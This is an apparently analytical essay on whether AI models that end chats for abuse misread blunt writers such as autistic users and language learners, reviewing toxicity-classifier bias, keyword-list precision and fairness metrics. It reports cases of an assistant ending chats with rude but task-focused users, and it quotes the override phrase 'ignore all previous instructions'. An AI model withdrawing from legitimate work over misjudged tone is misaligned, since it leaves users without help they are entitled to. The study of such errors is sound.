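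Readers can react badly to a message even when they know its writer is still learning the language. In the blog post *Dear teacher, I want to know what is the deadline?* (2012), a lecturer acknowledges that email conventions are a serious problem for non-native students but admits that their daily messages "make me see red". The example in the post begins with "Dear", ends with "Thank you very much" and asks "I want know what's the deadline?" The grammar identifies the writer as a learner, but the lecturer was still annoyed. This is one lecturer's reaction, so it proves little beyond the fact that this can happen.

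An assistant could make the same allowance, because the clues are in the text. A language model can detect a missing "to" or an unusual word order at least as well as a lecturer can. Models may already make this allowance because they learned from the writing of people who do, or they may have learned to respond as the irritated lecturer did. Researchers could test this cheaply by sending the same curt corrections in fluent English and in typical learner English, then comparing how often each model objects or withdraws.

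Whether an assistant should make this allowance is a harder question. Leniency towards broken English has the same drawbacks as excusing people like Tom, since it encourages guessing about users' backgrounds and abusive users could fake the mistakes. Some learners really are abusive, and leniency would also favour people who write English badly over those who have learned it well.

It would be simpler for the assistant to give a missing softener almost no weight, whoever the writer is. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of abusive messages and 30% of ordinary ones are direct. Directness is then three times as common in abuse, which makes it a useful clue. But if a group words 63% of its ordinary requests directly, as the Cypriot students did, the ratio falls to 90/63, or about 1.4, and directness becomes a weak clue. A model that had learned the first ratio would overestimate hostility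 in this group's messages. Ignoring directness altogether would lose little, because sustained abuse usually contains insults or threats as well.

### Native speakers who are simply blunt

Many people with no diagnosis write bluntly in their first language, some because they dislike padding. A builder used to texting suppliers "20 elbows, 15mm, Friday" may write to an assistant the same way, and a programmer who has spent decades typing terminal commands may too.

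Native speakers don't share one standard of directness either. *Mr Paul* describes a 2012 comparison by Andrew Merrison and colleagues in which British students' emails to staff were both more direct and more deferential than Australian students'. *Mr Paul* also suggests that text messaging has made young people's writing more direct, which would apply to native speakers as much as to learners.

If an assistant closes the builder's chat for abuse, the builder can object that the accusation is false, because the builder was ordering pipe fittings. That objection is as good as an autistic user's or a learner's, and it doesn't require explaining why anyone writes that way. Of the five premises, only the third, about unequal mistakes, depends on belonging to a group.

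The builder can't as easily make the further complaint that the system disadvantages people for a trait protected by discrimination law, such as disability or ethnic origin. There are also moral reasons to take that complaint seriously. People in these groups may already have been misread many times, unlike the builder. Changing style is also probably easier for the builder, who knows the softer forms and chooses not to use them.

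That last reason is weaker than it looks, because a warning may surprise someone who has typed commands to machines for thirty years as much as it would any learner. And the builder's ability to write differently doesn't make the accusation of abuse true.

A setting that users unlock by disclosing autism or a first language would not protect blunt native speakers without a diagnosis, such as the builder, from the same mistake. The assistant could help them too by asking what is wrong before objecting to the tone, as it could have done with Tom.

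### What learners share with neurodivergent writers

A language learner and an autistic user can send the same unsoftened correction, mean nothing hostile by it, and have a reader judge it by the majority's habits, but the two have different options.

Learners can study how to make polite requests in English. "Could you" is quick to learn, but knowing when English speakers expect more politeness than that takes far longer. Halenko and Winder compared 315 real request emails by Chinese and British students and followed the Chinese students through ten months in Britain. Living there and writing emails in English barely changed how they made requests. Explicit teaching might do more, but a company can't assume that learners will pick up the conventions with time.

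Many autistic people have learned the conventions too, but often find it an effort to constantly apply rules that don't come naturally, which is part of what makes masking tiring. A language learner may find softening laborious for years and then stop noticing it, while some autistic people never stop noticing the effort.

Learners' writing is also more likely to contain clues to why it is direct. The errors in "I want know what's the deadline?" suggest an innocent reason for its directness, whereas an autistic writer's "What is the deadline?" contains no such clue. This advantage shrinks as a learner's grammar improves, and a spelling or grammar checker can remove it at once by correcting the errors without adding softeners. The learner then looks like a fluent writer who has chosen to be curt. Either kind of user could explain their directness in the chat, but Wohn and colleagues found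 that mentioning autism changed the advice models gave, and their experiment didn't test what happens when someone mentions a second language.

Unlike autistic users, language learners may avoid some misunderstandings by writing in their first language, if the assistant handles it well. They can then use the softeners they grew up with, although the model still has to judge their writing by that language's conventions. Guey and colleagues found similar rates of hard disengagement in English and Chinese, which is mildly reassuring, but the users were abusive in both languages. For an autistic person writing in a second language, switching to their first would remove only one of the two reasons for being misread.

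## How accurately software detects hostility, and for whom it errs

People often like blunt writers a little less without finding them aggressive. The software an assistant uses to judge tone may repeat people's misreadings and can add mistakes of its own. The kinds of mistakes it makes depend on how it works.

### How software reaches a verdict

The simplest tool is a keyword list. A programmer lists patterns, such as "you are" followed by "useless", and the program flags any message that contains one. The rule is easy to inspect and produces the same result every time, but it only matches characters. A list that includes swear words flags a complaint about a "fucking date parser" but misses "Bless you, I know thinking is hard for you".

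A trained toxicity classifier learns from thousands of comments that people have labeled toxic or harmless. Training adjusts its scores to match those labels. Perspective, a widely used classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, gives each comment a score from 0 to 1 for how likely readers are to find it toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive someone out of a discussion. Whoever uses the score chooses the threshold for action. A classifier can catch insults that aren't on any word list, but it typically scores one message at a time, with no information about who wrote it or what came before. It can also learn accidental associations, so a word that occurs mostly in hostile comments may raise the score on its own.

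A language model can also judge whether a text is hostile, using written instructions such as a definition of abuse. If it has the whole conversation, it can consider what the user wanted and how often the assistant failed, which should help it avoid mistaking pasted insults or repeated corrections for hostility. An assistant that can end its own chats makes the same kind of judgment, but about a conversation it took part in.

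These verdicts depend heavily on the model. *xList-Hate* (2026) reviews earlier work in which language models often disagreed markedly about whether the same text was hateful. No model can recover information that the text leaves out, as a test in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) illustrates. A language model sorted remarks by Brown and Levinson's politeness strategies, which range from bald statements to hints. It matched the researchers' own labels on 91% of 43 items, but only 70% of the labels on 135 remarks from another team's dataset of feedback on things like recitals and presentations.

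On that second set, the model recognised all 31 bald remarks but only 1 of 14 hints. The people who labelled the set knew what each speaker privately thought, while the model had only the words. "It was interesting" is a veiled criticism from someone whose private rating was 0 out of 3, but it could be sincere from someone else. The judges also had only the words, so none could tell Nadia from Tom. The test didn't cover whether a model infers hostility when it notices that a message has no softeners, so the perfect score on bald remarks doesn't show that blunt users would be judged fairly.

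### Two detectors on 1.5 million messages

*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) reports the largest check for hostility in messages to AI models. It covers 777,453 English conversations from April to August 2023, containing about 1.5 million user messages. Most come from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. The researchers wrote a keyword list to find eight kinds of hostility or pressure towards the assistant. They also used results from OpenAI's moderation tool, a trained classifier, which were included with the data.

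The list flagged 31,755 messages, and the classifier flagged 16,484 for harassment or hate. Only 3,240 messages appeared in both sets. Cohen's kappa was 0.12, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

The main reason is that the two tools detect different things. Many of the messages the classifier flagged were requests for toxic content, such as a racist joke, from users who weren't attacking the assistant. Of 223 messages that the classifier flagged for harassment but the list didn't, only 8.1% contained hostility towards the assistant. Among messages that both tools flagged, 35% did. A company that treated a general toxicity flag as proof of abuse towards its model would have been wrong about most of the flagged messages in this collection.

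Zeng and colleagues also estimated the list's precision. They gave a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, up to 80 flagged messages from each category and told it to accept only those in which users were speaking to the assistant in their own voice. Quotations, fiction, code and hostility towards third parties counted as errors.

| What the list was looking for | Genuine cases | Precision |
|---|---|---|
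| Attempts to override the model's rules | 61 of 74 | 82.4% |
| Sexual coercion | 57 of 78 | 73.1% |
| Threats | 36 of 73 | 49.3% |
| False claims of authority and similar deception | 9 of 23 | 39.1% |
| Insults | 21 of 70 | 30.0% |
| Demanding speech | 13 of 79 | 16.5% |
| Profanity | 9 of 78 | 11.5% |
| Hatred of an identity group | 1 of 76 | 1.3% |

The list did well with stock phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions", which few people type innocently, but much worse with insults, demands and swearing, the categories closest to tone.

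At least one detector flagged 4.96% of user messages, but that includes everything the classifier treats as harmful, such as sexual content. Counting only the list's flags and the classifier's flags for harassment or hate gives 3.00%. After correcting for precision, the researchers estimate that users mistreated the assistant in 0.90% of messages (95% interval 0.82% to 0.99%). On that estimate, about 70% of the flags in the narrower set were wrong. The 0.90% also covers more than insults and threats, since about half of the list's confirmed cases involved coercion or solicitation.

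The correction also has weaknesses. The judging model received each message without the surrounding conversation, and sometimes without the words that had triggered the flag, because the stored text stopped at 600 characters. One of the researchers rechecked 107 items without seeing the model's verdicts and mostly agreed with them, but that check covered only one of the list's categories, profanity. The researcher also reviewed 29 messages that neither tool had flagged and found 4 missed cases, all involving solicitation or role-play pressure.

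The collection isn't typical of ordinary use either. People often went to these sites to test models, including by trying to break their rules, and the models are now very old. So the 0.90% is not an estimate of how often people mistreat today's assistants.

### Demands that aren't hostile

The "demanding speech" category matters most to blunt writers. Its patterns include "get to the point", "give me a direct answer", "just answer the question", "I told you" and "yes or no". Someone who dislikes padding might type several of these in a morning without feeling hostile.

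The category flagged 0.45% of messages, or roughly 6,700. Its estimated precision was 16.5%, which means about 5,600 of those flags were errors. That estimate rests on 79 messages, so the true precision could plausibly be from 10% to 26%, which is still low.

Zeng and colleagues attribute many of these 5,600 errors to classification prompts, in which a user gives the model a sorting task and asks for a "yes or no" answer. A user who writes "Is this review positive? Yes or no?" is specifying a format and may be perfectly courteous. The study doesn't report how many of the other errors were curt corrections, so it can't show how often the list would wrongly flag a direct person.

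Even messages that the judge accepted as demanding may not be abusive. The paper's paraphrased example of genuine demanding speech is "do not apologise, do not add disclaimers, just answer", which is direct but demeans and threatens nobody. Zeng and colleagues had reason to count it, since they were also measuring pressure on the model's behaviour. But a product that used this category to detect abuse would wrongly flag messages like this one, which the study counts as correctly classified.

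This evidence indirectly supports the second premise, that assistants sometimes withdraw when the user meant no abuse. It shows that a keyword list often mistakes harmless messages for hostile ones, especially when it relies on tone. It doesn't show that any assistant closed a chat as a result, and Claude's tool for ending chats leaves that decision to the model. Mehta's test provides more direct evidence, but only from two cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended chats with users who were rude but working on a task.

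### Hostility after an apology

Zeng and colleagues also found that the keyword list flagged the user's next message as hostile after 3.16% of replies in which the assistant apologised, compared with 1.66% of other replies.

The list itself could explain part of the link between apologies and flags, because it counts "stop apologizing" as a demanding phrase. But the link remained when the researchers excluded demanding speech, profanity and identity hatred, and also when they used the classifier's flags instead. It appeared in 20 of the 23 models they could test separately. Accounting for conversations that had already turned hostile before the apology weakened the link, but the odds of a flag were still 25% higher after an apology using the list and 64% higher using the classifier.

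An apology often means the assistant has just failed. In a small sample, more than half of the genuine apologies came with a refusal or no real answer. A user who asks three times for a missing column and gets three apologies has a reason to become curt, and a judge that reads only the user's messages will miss that reason. In conversations with at least twelve user messages, flags for insults, threats and profanity rose from 0.53% of second messages to 1.25% of twelfth messages, which is consistent with growing frustration.

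The study can't show that apologies cause hostility, since difficult tasks could produce both. Across models the relation was reversed, with those that apologised more receiving less hostility. The researchers think this is because better-trained models both apologise more and attract calmer users. Rates of harassment varied thirteenfold between models, and most of the difference was already present in users' opening messages.

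### Predicting that a conversation will go wrong

Anthropic's 2025 rules allow Claude to end a chat when no hope of a productive exchange remains, so the decision depends partly on predicting how the chat would go. *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 13 models predict that an online discussion between people will end in a personal attack. The test used 19,578 conversations from ChangeMyView, a debating forum on Reddit. Half ended with a comment that moderators removed for rudeness or hostility. Each model read a conversation one comment at a time and could predict an attack at any point before the end.

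The best model, Gemma 2 9B, classified about 71% of the conversations correctly. It flagged 76% of those that ended in an attack, but it also wrongly flagged 34% of those that stayed civil. The false alarm rates of the 13 models ranged from 33% to 56%.

A much larger share of alarms would be false in a setting where attacks are rare. If 100 of 10,000 conversations were heading for an attack, Gemma 2 would catch about 76 of them and raise false alarms in about 3,400 others, so only about 2% of its alarms would be right. A company would presumably choose a stricter threshold, which would reduce false alarms but miss more attacks. The models were also small and were predicting arguments between people, so the figures don't carry over to Claude.

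In 8.4% of all the test conversations, Gemma 2 predicted an attack and then rightly withdrew the prediction as more comments arrived. Software can benefit from these corrections only if it waits after the first alarm, as Anthropic's rule of several attempts requires.

### Who bore the errors in earlier tools

The third premise is that the software errs more for some people than for others, which a high overall error rate doesn't establish. Research on this covers two kinds of bias. Software can give high toxicity scores to text about a group, such as "I am a deaf person." It can also give them to text by the group's members, whatever the subject, because they write in an unfamiliar way. The objection is mainly about the second kind, since an autistic user who wants row 9 corrected has no reason to mention autism.

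In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied how classifiers treat tweets in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. They used two collections, of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets, that paid online workers had labelled for offensive or abusive language. They estimated from each tweet's vocabulary whether it was in African American English or in what they call White-aligned English. They then trained a classifier on each collection and counted its false positives, meaning tweets that the classifier labelled offensive or abusive but the workers hadn't.

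The classifier trained on the smaller collection wrongly labeled 46.3% of such tweets in African American English offensive, compared with 9.0% in White-aligned English. The one trained on the larger collection wrongly labeled 26.0% and 4.5% abusive, respectively. The researchers also ran the classifiers on 5.4 million tweets by people who had stated their race. Tweets by African Americans were about 1.5 times as likely as those by White authors to be labeled offensive or abusive.

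The classifier with the 46.3% error rate was more accurate overall on tweets in African American English (94.3%) than on those in White-aligned English (87.5%). This happened because the workers had labelled most of the African American English tweets offensive, which left few harmless ones for the classifier to get wrong. A company that checked only overall accuracy would have concluded that its tool worked better for Black users.

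*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) reports systematic racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five sets of labelled tweets, so the result doesn't depend on one badly labelled set.

Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023), in *Toxic Bias*, found that Perspective gave German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines much higher toxicity scores than machine translations of the same tweets into English. The median score was 0.132 in German and 0.012 in English. In a sample of 10,000 tweets, a site that removed everything above 0.7, the threshold Perspective recommended, would have removed about ten times as many in German as in English. Across the thresholds the researchers tried, the typical increase from English to German was more than fourfold.

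Italian tweets scored almost the same before and after translation, which suggests that translation doesn't simply remove the insults. German summaries of Wikipedia articles also scored higher than English ones, though encyclopedia text is unlikely to be rude.

The evidence points to a technical fault, rather than stereotypical German directness, as the cause of this result. A few exact scores recurred so often that they made up more than 10% of all scores for tweets from German-speaking countries, a pattern the researchers didn't find elsewhere. They couldn't trace it to particular words or to letters such as "ü". The study shows that a widely used tool can put writers of one language at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to the content or politeness of their writing.

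In *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* (2020), Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues studied bias against text about a group. They took 1,000 Reddit sentences containing "he" or "she", replaced the pronoun with each of 56 phrases for disabled people, and measured how Perspective's score changed. Phrases that disability and accessibility guidelines recommend raised the score by 0.007 on average, and phrases the guidelines advise against raised it by 0.057.

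Those averages are small, but the scores of short sentences could change much more. "I am a person" scored 0.08, "I am a deaf person" 0.44 and "I am a person with mental illness" 0.62. Associations in the training data probably explain this. In one large set of labelled comments, 21% of those mentioning mental illness were toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. Those mentioning mental illness also often discussed guns, homelessness or drugs. *Automated Ableism* (2023) later tested four commercial tools for sentiment and two for toxicity, and found significant bias against disability terms in all of them.

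A blunt user may disclose a disability to explain their tone and prevent a misunderstanding. Because the disclosure mentions a group, it could itself raise the message's toxicity score with a classifier like the 2020 version of Perspective.

### Whether newer software has narrowed the gaps

Trained classifiers still show the old patterns of error. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) tested five commercial moderation services, including those of OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, with five million queries. The services often relied on words for groups, such as "black", to predict hate speech. They too often flagged reclaimed slurs and replies to hate speech, and they missed hate expressed indirectly. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the rest. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) examined text written by group members and found that toxic-bert, a widely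 used free classifier, scored African American English 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English on average. These unequal scores cause unequal removals once someone sets the score at which text is removed. Ghimire considers that apparently neutral choice the greater concern.

The evidence is more mixed for language models used as judges. In *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024) asked three small models to rate the toxicity of the same statements in 60 varieties of ten language groups, from Arabic to Finnish. The models' accuracy in a dialect differed from their accuracy in the standard language by only about 4 percentage points on average, but their accuracy was poor. They matched human ratings, sorted into a few levels of toxicity, only about 49% of the time.

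Detection software can also be similarly accurate on two dialects but have different false positive rates. In Sap's study, the software was more accurate on one dialect than the other, yet its false positive rate on that dialect was five times as high. Faisal and colleagues compared only accuracy. Most of their dialect text was standard sentences converted by software, so it may lack much of what distinguishes real speakers' language.

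*Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) found a larger gap in an audit of automatic judges. One judging model correctly identified whether an AI system had refused a request in 90% of standard Arabic cases, but only 77.5% of cases in Arabizi, the informal spelling of Arabic in Latin letters. A second model reached 87.5% on Arabizi. Human annotators also agreed with each other less often on Arabizi than overall. The audit didn't test hostility detection, but it suggests that a judge can be less reliable with informal writing and that another model may do better on the same text.

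Other studies measure language models' bias against people who write in particular dialects. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) tested ten models. All ten associated African American English with more negative adjectives when the scenario was about a roommate, and nine did when it was about a neighbour. The models came from several parts of the world, so the bias isn't confined to American companies. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) used 350 texts in seven German dialects and their standard German equivalents, and found bias against the dialect writers in models including GPT-5 Mini. Associating a writer with negative adjectives is different from classifying a message as abusive, but a model that does the first might also be more likely to classify that writer's ambiguous messages as hostile.

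Models may not behave as these associations suggest. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) found that Gemma 3 evaded requests without openly refusing them for 5.3% of prompts in African American English and 4.3% in the control condition. With about 2,200 prompts per condition, that difference could easily be chance. The rate was 28.6% when the prompt stated that the user was Black and 20.0% when it stated that the user was White. For this model, stating an identity mattered far more than writing in a dialect. Wohn and colleagues found a similar effect when users disclosed autism.

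Language models used to detect hate speech also treat text about different groups unequally. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) put the names of different groups into identical sentences. Two of the models missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. High overall accuracy hid the difference, as in 2019.

These results don't show a trend, because the studies measured different things in different systems. The equal accuracy across dialects and the small effect of dialect on Gemma 3's evasions are encouraging, but the negative attitudes and the gaps in commercial tools are not. Repeating Sap's false-positive comparison on current assistants, using whole conversations in which real users are complaining, would give a direct answer.

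### Text by autistic writers

The closest published test on autistic people's writing appears to concern the detection of AI-written text rather than hostility. In *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) examined complaints that this kind of software wrongly flags autistic writers. They ran 59,947 Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019. The posts came from 13 forums about autism, where most writers describe themselves as autistic, and 12 general forums with similar personal stories.

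The detector flagged 1.9% of posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. The odds of a flag were 25% higher for the autism forums after adjustment for length and several features of style. When the researchers cut every post to exactly 300 words, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%, and the odds were 50% higher for the autism forums. The absolute gap was four or five posts in a thousand.

Chambers and Kelley couldn't verify who was autistic, and autistic people also post in general forums, which would tend to hide a real difference. The topics weren't matched, so differences in subject matter may have affected the detector's results. Neither the predictability of the wording nor the variation in sentence length explained the gap. The result makes it more plausible that software can treat autistic people's writing differently even when nothing labels the writer as autistic. It can't be used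 to infer how software would rate the hostility of that writing, because text can look machine-made without looking rude.

Studies of autism and hateful language are closer to the subject, but they examine text about autistic people rather than how software judges autistic people's own writing. *AUTALIC* (2024) is a collection of Reddit sentences, some by autistic writers, labelled for whether they demean autistic people. Even leading language models agreed poorly with the human labels, and the paper notes that autistic people disagree about what is demeaning.

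*Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication* (Rizvi, Rizvi and colleagues, 2026) compared how two autistic adults and language models reasoned about 15 sentences from this collection. In one sentence, the writer found it funny that their mother still denied their autism. The autistic readers recognised a personal story, but the model DeepSeek-R1 14B flagged the sentence as prejudiced against autistic people. Models repeatedly made this kind of mistake with personal anecdotes, and they tended to give a definite verdict where the human readers left the question open. The researchers call the comparison exploratory, and the two readers disagreed about three of the sentences. The comparison suggests that a model can mistake someone's account of their own life for an attack, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

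Benchmarks for neurodivergent users do not always test whether a model misjudges the user's tone. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (2026), for example, analyses 576 replies to see how models change the style of their answers when they have information about a user's neurodivergence.

### The labelling problem

A test of how well software detects hostility in autistic people's messages would need correct answers to compare the software's output with, and these normally come from human annotators. If the annotators misread the messages, their mistakes become part of the test's correct answers.

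Suppose autistic users write 100 blunt messages, none of them hostile, and a panel of mostly non-autistic annotators labels 20 of them hostile. A classifier that reproduces every label will score 100% accuracy against those labels, with no false positives, yet it will wrongly flag 20 of the 100 messages as hostile. Better engineering won't reveal the problem, because the classifier is already doing what its developers trained it to do. A panel of fluent native speakers could create the same problem for language learners.

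Sap and colleagues showed that labels depend on what annotators know. They asked online workers, 75% of whom described themselves as White, to judge 1,351 tweets. Without extra information, workers judged that tweets in African American English could offend someone 42.5% of the time. When the researchers told workers which dialect it was and asked them to consider it, the share fell to 33.1%. The tweets were the same, so the earlier labels partly reflected the workers' unfamiliarity with the dialect. The false positive rates from the same study may therefore be too low, because the researchers counted the classifier as correct when it agreed with workers who had wrongly labelled a harmless tweet offensive.

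Adding a few annotators from the affected group does little if a majority vote decides each label. If 3% of annotators are autistic and five of them, chosen at random, vote on each message, autistic people will form a majority on only about one message in 4,000. Rizvi and colleagues criticise majority voting for this reason. Their labels give more weight to annotators who are autistic or hold accepting attitudes towards autistic people. This can correct a misreading that the majority shares, but someone must decide whose judgement counts more, and autistic annotators don't all agree.

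A language model can learn people's ideas of politeness even without being trained on hostility labels, because companies train assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) reports bias against African American Language in reward models, which score possible answers during this kind of training. Using one language model to check another can also hide mistakes that both make. If the model that checked Zeng's keyword list tends to mistake blunt messages for hostile ones, it will have confirmed some flags it should have rejected, and the list's true precision will be even lower than the estimate.

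The person who wrote a message can supply information that annotators lack. Researchers could ask autistic users, language learners and others to share messages in which they corrected an assistant, and to say at the time whether they were annoyed, joking or reporting a fault. Some people would not accurately report a wish to hurt, and volunteers might be unusually careful writers.

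## Measuring unequal error

Even with trustworthy labels showing which conversations were abusive, researchers would have to decide what to compare between groups. The easiest comparison is how often the assistant closes each group's chats, but it is also the least informative.

### What to compare

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| False positive rate | non-abusive chats ended ÷ all non-abusive chats |
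| Equal false positive rates | false positive rate in group A = false positive rate in group B |
| Calibration within groups | of the chats with score *s*, the share that are abusive = *s*, in A and in B |
| Ratio of termination rates | (chats ended ÷ all chats, in B) ÷ (chats ended ÷ all chats, in A) |

The false positive rate is the risk, for someone who isn't being abusive, that the assistant will end any given chat. If the rate is the same in both groups, an autistic user who means no harm is, on average, as likely to have a chat ended as anyone else who means no harm.

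Calibration applies to detectors that give a score. Of the chats scored at 0.8, about 80% should be abusive, whichever group wrote them. For an assistant that only closes a chat or leaves it open, the nearest equivalent is equal precision, meaning that a closed chat is as likely to have been abusive in one group as in the other. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls this predictive parity. Calibrated scores don't guarantee equal precision, because one group's scores may cluster just above the threshold for ending a chat while the other's lie far above it.

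A company can calculate the ratio of groups' termination rates without judging who was abusive, as long as it knows which group each user belongs to. To calculate error rates, it also needs a reliable judgment of who was abusive. Bargh (2026) notes in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* that reliable correct answers aren't always available.

The most important error measure depends on what happens after a flag. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts a screening test that only triggers a second look, where missed cases may matter most, with a decision to detain someone, where fairness requires equal false positive rates. Closing a chat is far milder than detention, but it also penalises the user because of the flag. If the assistant only asked what the user meant, a false positive would do much less harm.

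### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. Group A has 1,000,000 conversations and group B has 30,000. Abuse is equally common in both groups, and the detector catches the same share of it in each, but the share of harmless conversations it wrongly ends is four times as large in group B as in group A.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000,000 | 30,000 |
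| Abusive (0.5%) | 5,000 | 150 |
| Abusive and ended (80% of those) | 4,000 | 120 |
| Not abusive | 995,000 | 29,850 |
| False positive rate | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| Not abusive but ended | about 498 | about 60 |
| Precision | 4,000 ÷ 4,498 = 89% | 120 ÷ 180 = 67% |

The assistant ends one in three of its closed chats in group B by mistake, compared with one in nine in group A. Combined precision is 88%, so a company that looked only at that figure would miss the gap. Group B has 3% of the conversations but 11% of the wrongful endings. Group A still has most of the wrongful endings, so a company that wanted to spare as many people as possible would try to reduce the overall error rate as well as the gap.

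Both false positive rates look tiny until someone uses the assistant every day. For a user who has 500 conversations a year, none of them abusive, the chance of at least one wrongful ending is

1 − (1 − false positive rate)^500

which comes to about 22% in group A and 63% in group B.

This assumes the conversations are independent, which is unlikely, because a person who writes bluntly in one chat probably does so in the next. Suppose all of group B's wrongly closed chats belonged to the bluntest tenth of its users. Only about 10% of the group would then have a chat wrongly closed in a year, but those users would average ten such chats each. The group's error rate would be the same as if the conversations were independent, so an audit should also report how many people the errors affect.

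### Why the ratio of terminations can't show a misfire

In the example, the assistant ends 0.45% of group A's conversations and 0.60% of group B's, a ratio of 1.33. That difference could have an innocent explanation, and there could be a serious problem even if the ratio were exactly 1. The table compares group A with three invented versions of group B. The detector catches 80% of abuse in each.

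| | Abuse | False positive rate | Chats ended | Ratio to A | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.50% | 0.05% | 0.45% | – | 89% |
| B, with more misfires | 0.50% | 0.20% | 0.60% | 1.33 | 67% |
| B, with more abuse | 0.69% | 0.05% | 0.60% | 1.33 | 92% |
| B, with more misfires and less abuse | 0.31% | 0.20% | 0.45% | 1.00 | 56% |

When group B has more abuse but no extra misfires, the ratio is 1.33, even though the detector treats harmless users in both groups alike. When group B has more misfires and less abuse, the ratio is 1, but nearly half of its closed chats were closed by mistake. Someone has to read the chats to find out which is happening.

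The four-fifths rule, a common rule of thumb for ratios, would miss the problem. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes this rule from US employment practice, which treats a protected group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the most favoured group's. In the original example, 99.55% of group A's conversations and 99.40% of group B's stay open. If staying open is the favourable outcome, group B's rate is over 99.8% of group A's and passes, even though group B's false positive rate is four times as high.

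### When one group really is more abusive

The best-known dispute over these measures concerned COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that among people who did not go on to reoffend, COMPAS had rated black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that high-risk ratings were equally accurate for both groups, and both claims were largely correct.

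Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that such conflicts are usually unavoidable. They considered calibration within groups together with two other conditions. In this setting, those two conditions require that abusive conversations get the same average score in both groups, and that non-abusive conversations do too. No method can meet all three conditions unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, meaning that the same share of each group's conversations is abusive.

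Chouldechova reached a similar result for yes-or-no decisions. It follows from an equation that holds for any detector, where *b* is the base rate and the catch rate is the share of abusive chats that the detector ends:

false positive rate = *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − precision)/precision × catch rate

If a detector has the same precision for two groups with different base rates, its false positive rate or its catch rate must differ between them. In the COMPAS data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a tool with equal precision for both groups had to have unequal error rates.

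This doesn't excuse the gap in the invented example. Abuse is equally common in both groups there, so it is mathematically possible for a better detector to give them the same false positive rate, catch rate and precision.

The result would matter if one group were abusive more often. Suppose abuse made up 1% of group B's conversations and 0.5% of group A's. With 89% precision and an 80% catch rate in both groups, the false positive rate would have to be 0.10% in group B, twice group A's. If the company instead lowered group B's rate to match group A's, precision would be 94% in group B and 89% in group A. The company could make a closed chat equally reliable evidence of abuse in both groups or protect harmless users equally, but not both. For a penalty, equal protection seems fairer, because a user who did nothing wrong shouldn't run a greater risk because of what others in the same group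 do.

A difference in abuse rates would have to be large to explain a large gap in errors. If precision and catch rates are the same for both groups, false positives can be four times as common in group B as in group A only if abuse is about four times as common too. Nobody has shown that autistic people, people with ADHD or people writing in a second language abuse assistants at a different rate from anyone else.

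The evidence of a difference between men and women is better. Heise online's *Men insult AI bots* reports a survey by Bitkom, a German industry association, in which 9% of men and 3% of women said they had insulted their chatbot. If serious abuse followed the same pattern, a detector with the same precision and catch rate for both groups would wrongly close harmless chats about three times as often for men as for women.

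Annotators who mistake bluntness for abuse would also inflate the measured rate of abuse in a group that writes bluntly. A company could then cite the impossibility result to defend errors that came from its own labels.

In practice the conflict may be milder than the theorem suggests. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes tests on 18 real datasets in which researchers found many models that came close to satisfying conflicting measures at once. But when the event is rare, a small absolute difference between groups can be a large relative one. A false positive rate of 0.2% is four times a rate of 0.05%, though they differ by only 0.15 percentage points.

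### The third of users who have sworn at a chatbot

In November 2026 several news outlets reported that about a third of American chatbot users had sworn at or insulted a chatbot. CNews' *Каждый третй пользователь из США ругает и оскорбляет нейросети* (2026) took the figure from The Register. 24 Канал's *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ* took it from Cawley's *Don't get irrit-AI-ted* (2026) in TechRadar. The figure originally came from Searchable, an analytics company.

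Searchable analysed 8 million messages that Americans sent to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude between September 2025 and September 2026. Some outlets called this a survey, but Searchable didn't ask people whether they had been rude. *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為* (葉, 2026) describes the messages as anonymous. 24 Канал describes them as voluntary, which probably means that the users agreed to share them. People who agree to share their chats may not be typical users.

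NEWStalk 870's *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?* quotes the main results: in the past year 33% of users had sworn at or insulted one of the three chatbots, and 19.1 of every 10,000 words were derogatory. The second figure counts swear words and slurs, so it has the same faults as a keyword list and doesn't measure abuse.

The press accounts agree that complaints with swearing were fixed less often, but their figures differ. According to 24 Канал, 31% of complaints with swearing ended in a fix and 35% stayed unresolved, compared with 41% and 24% of calm corrections. 葉 reports that 24% of complaints with insults and 35% of those without were resolved, but has probably confused these figures with the unresolved shares. The difference in fixes may simply be because the users who swore had harder problems.

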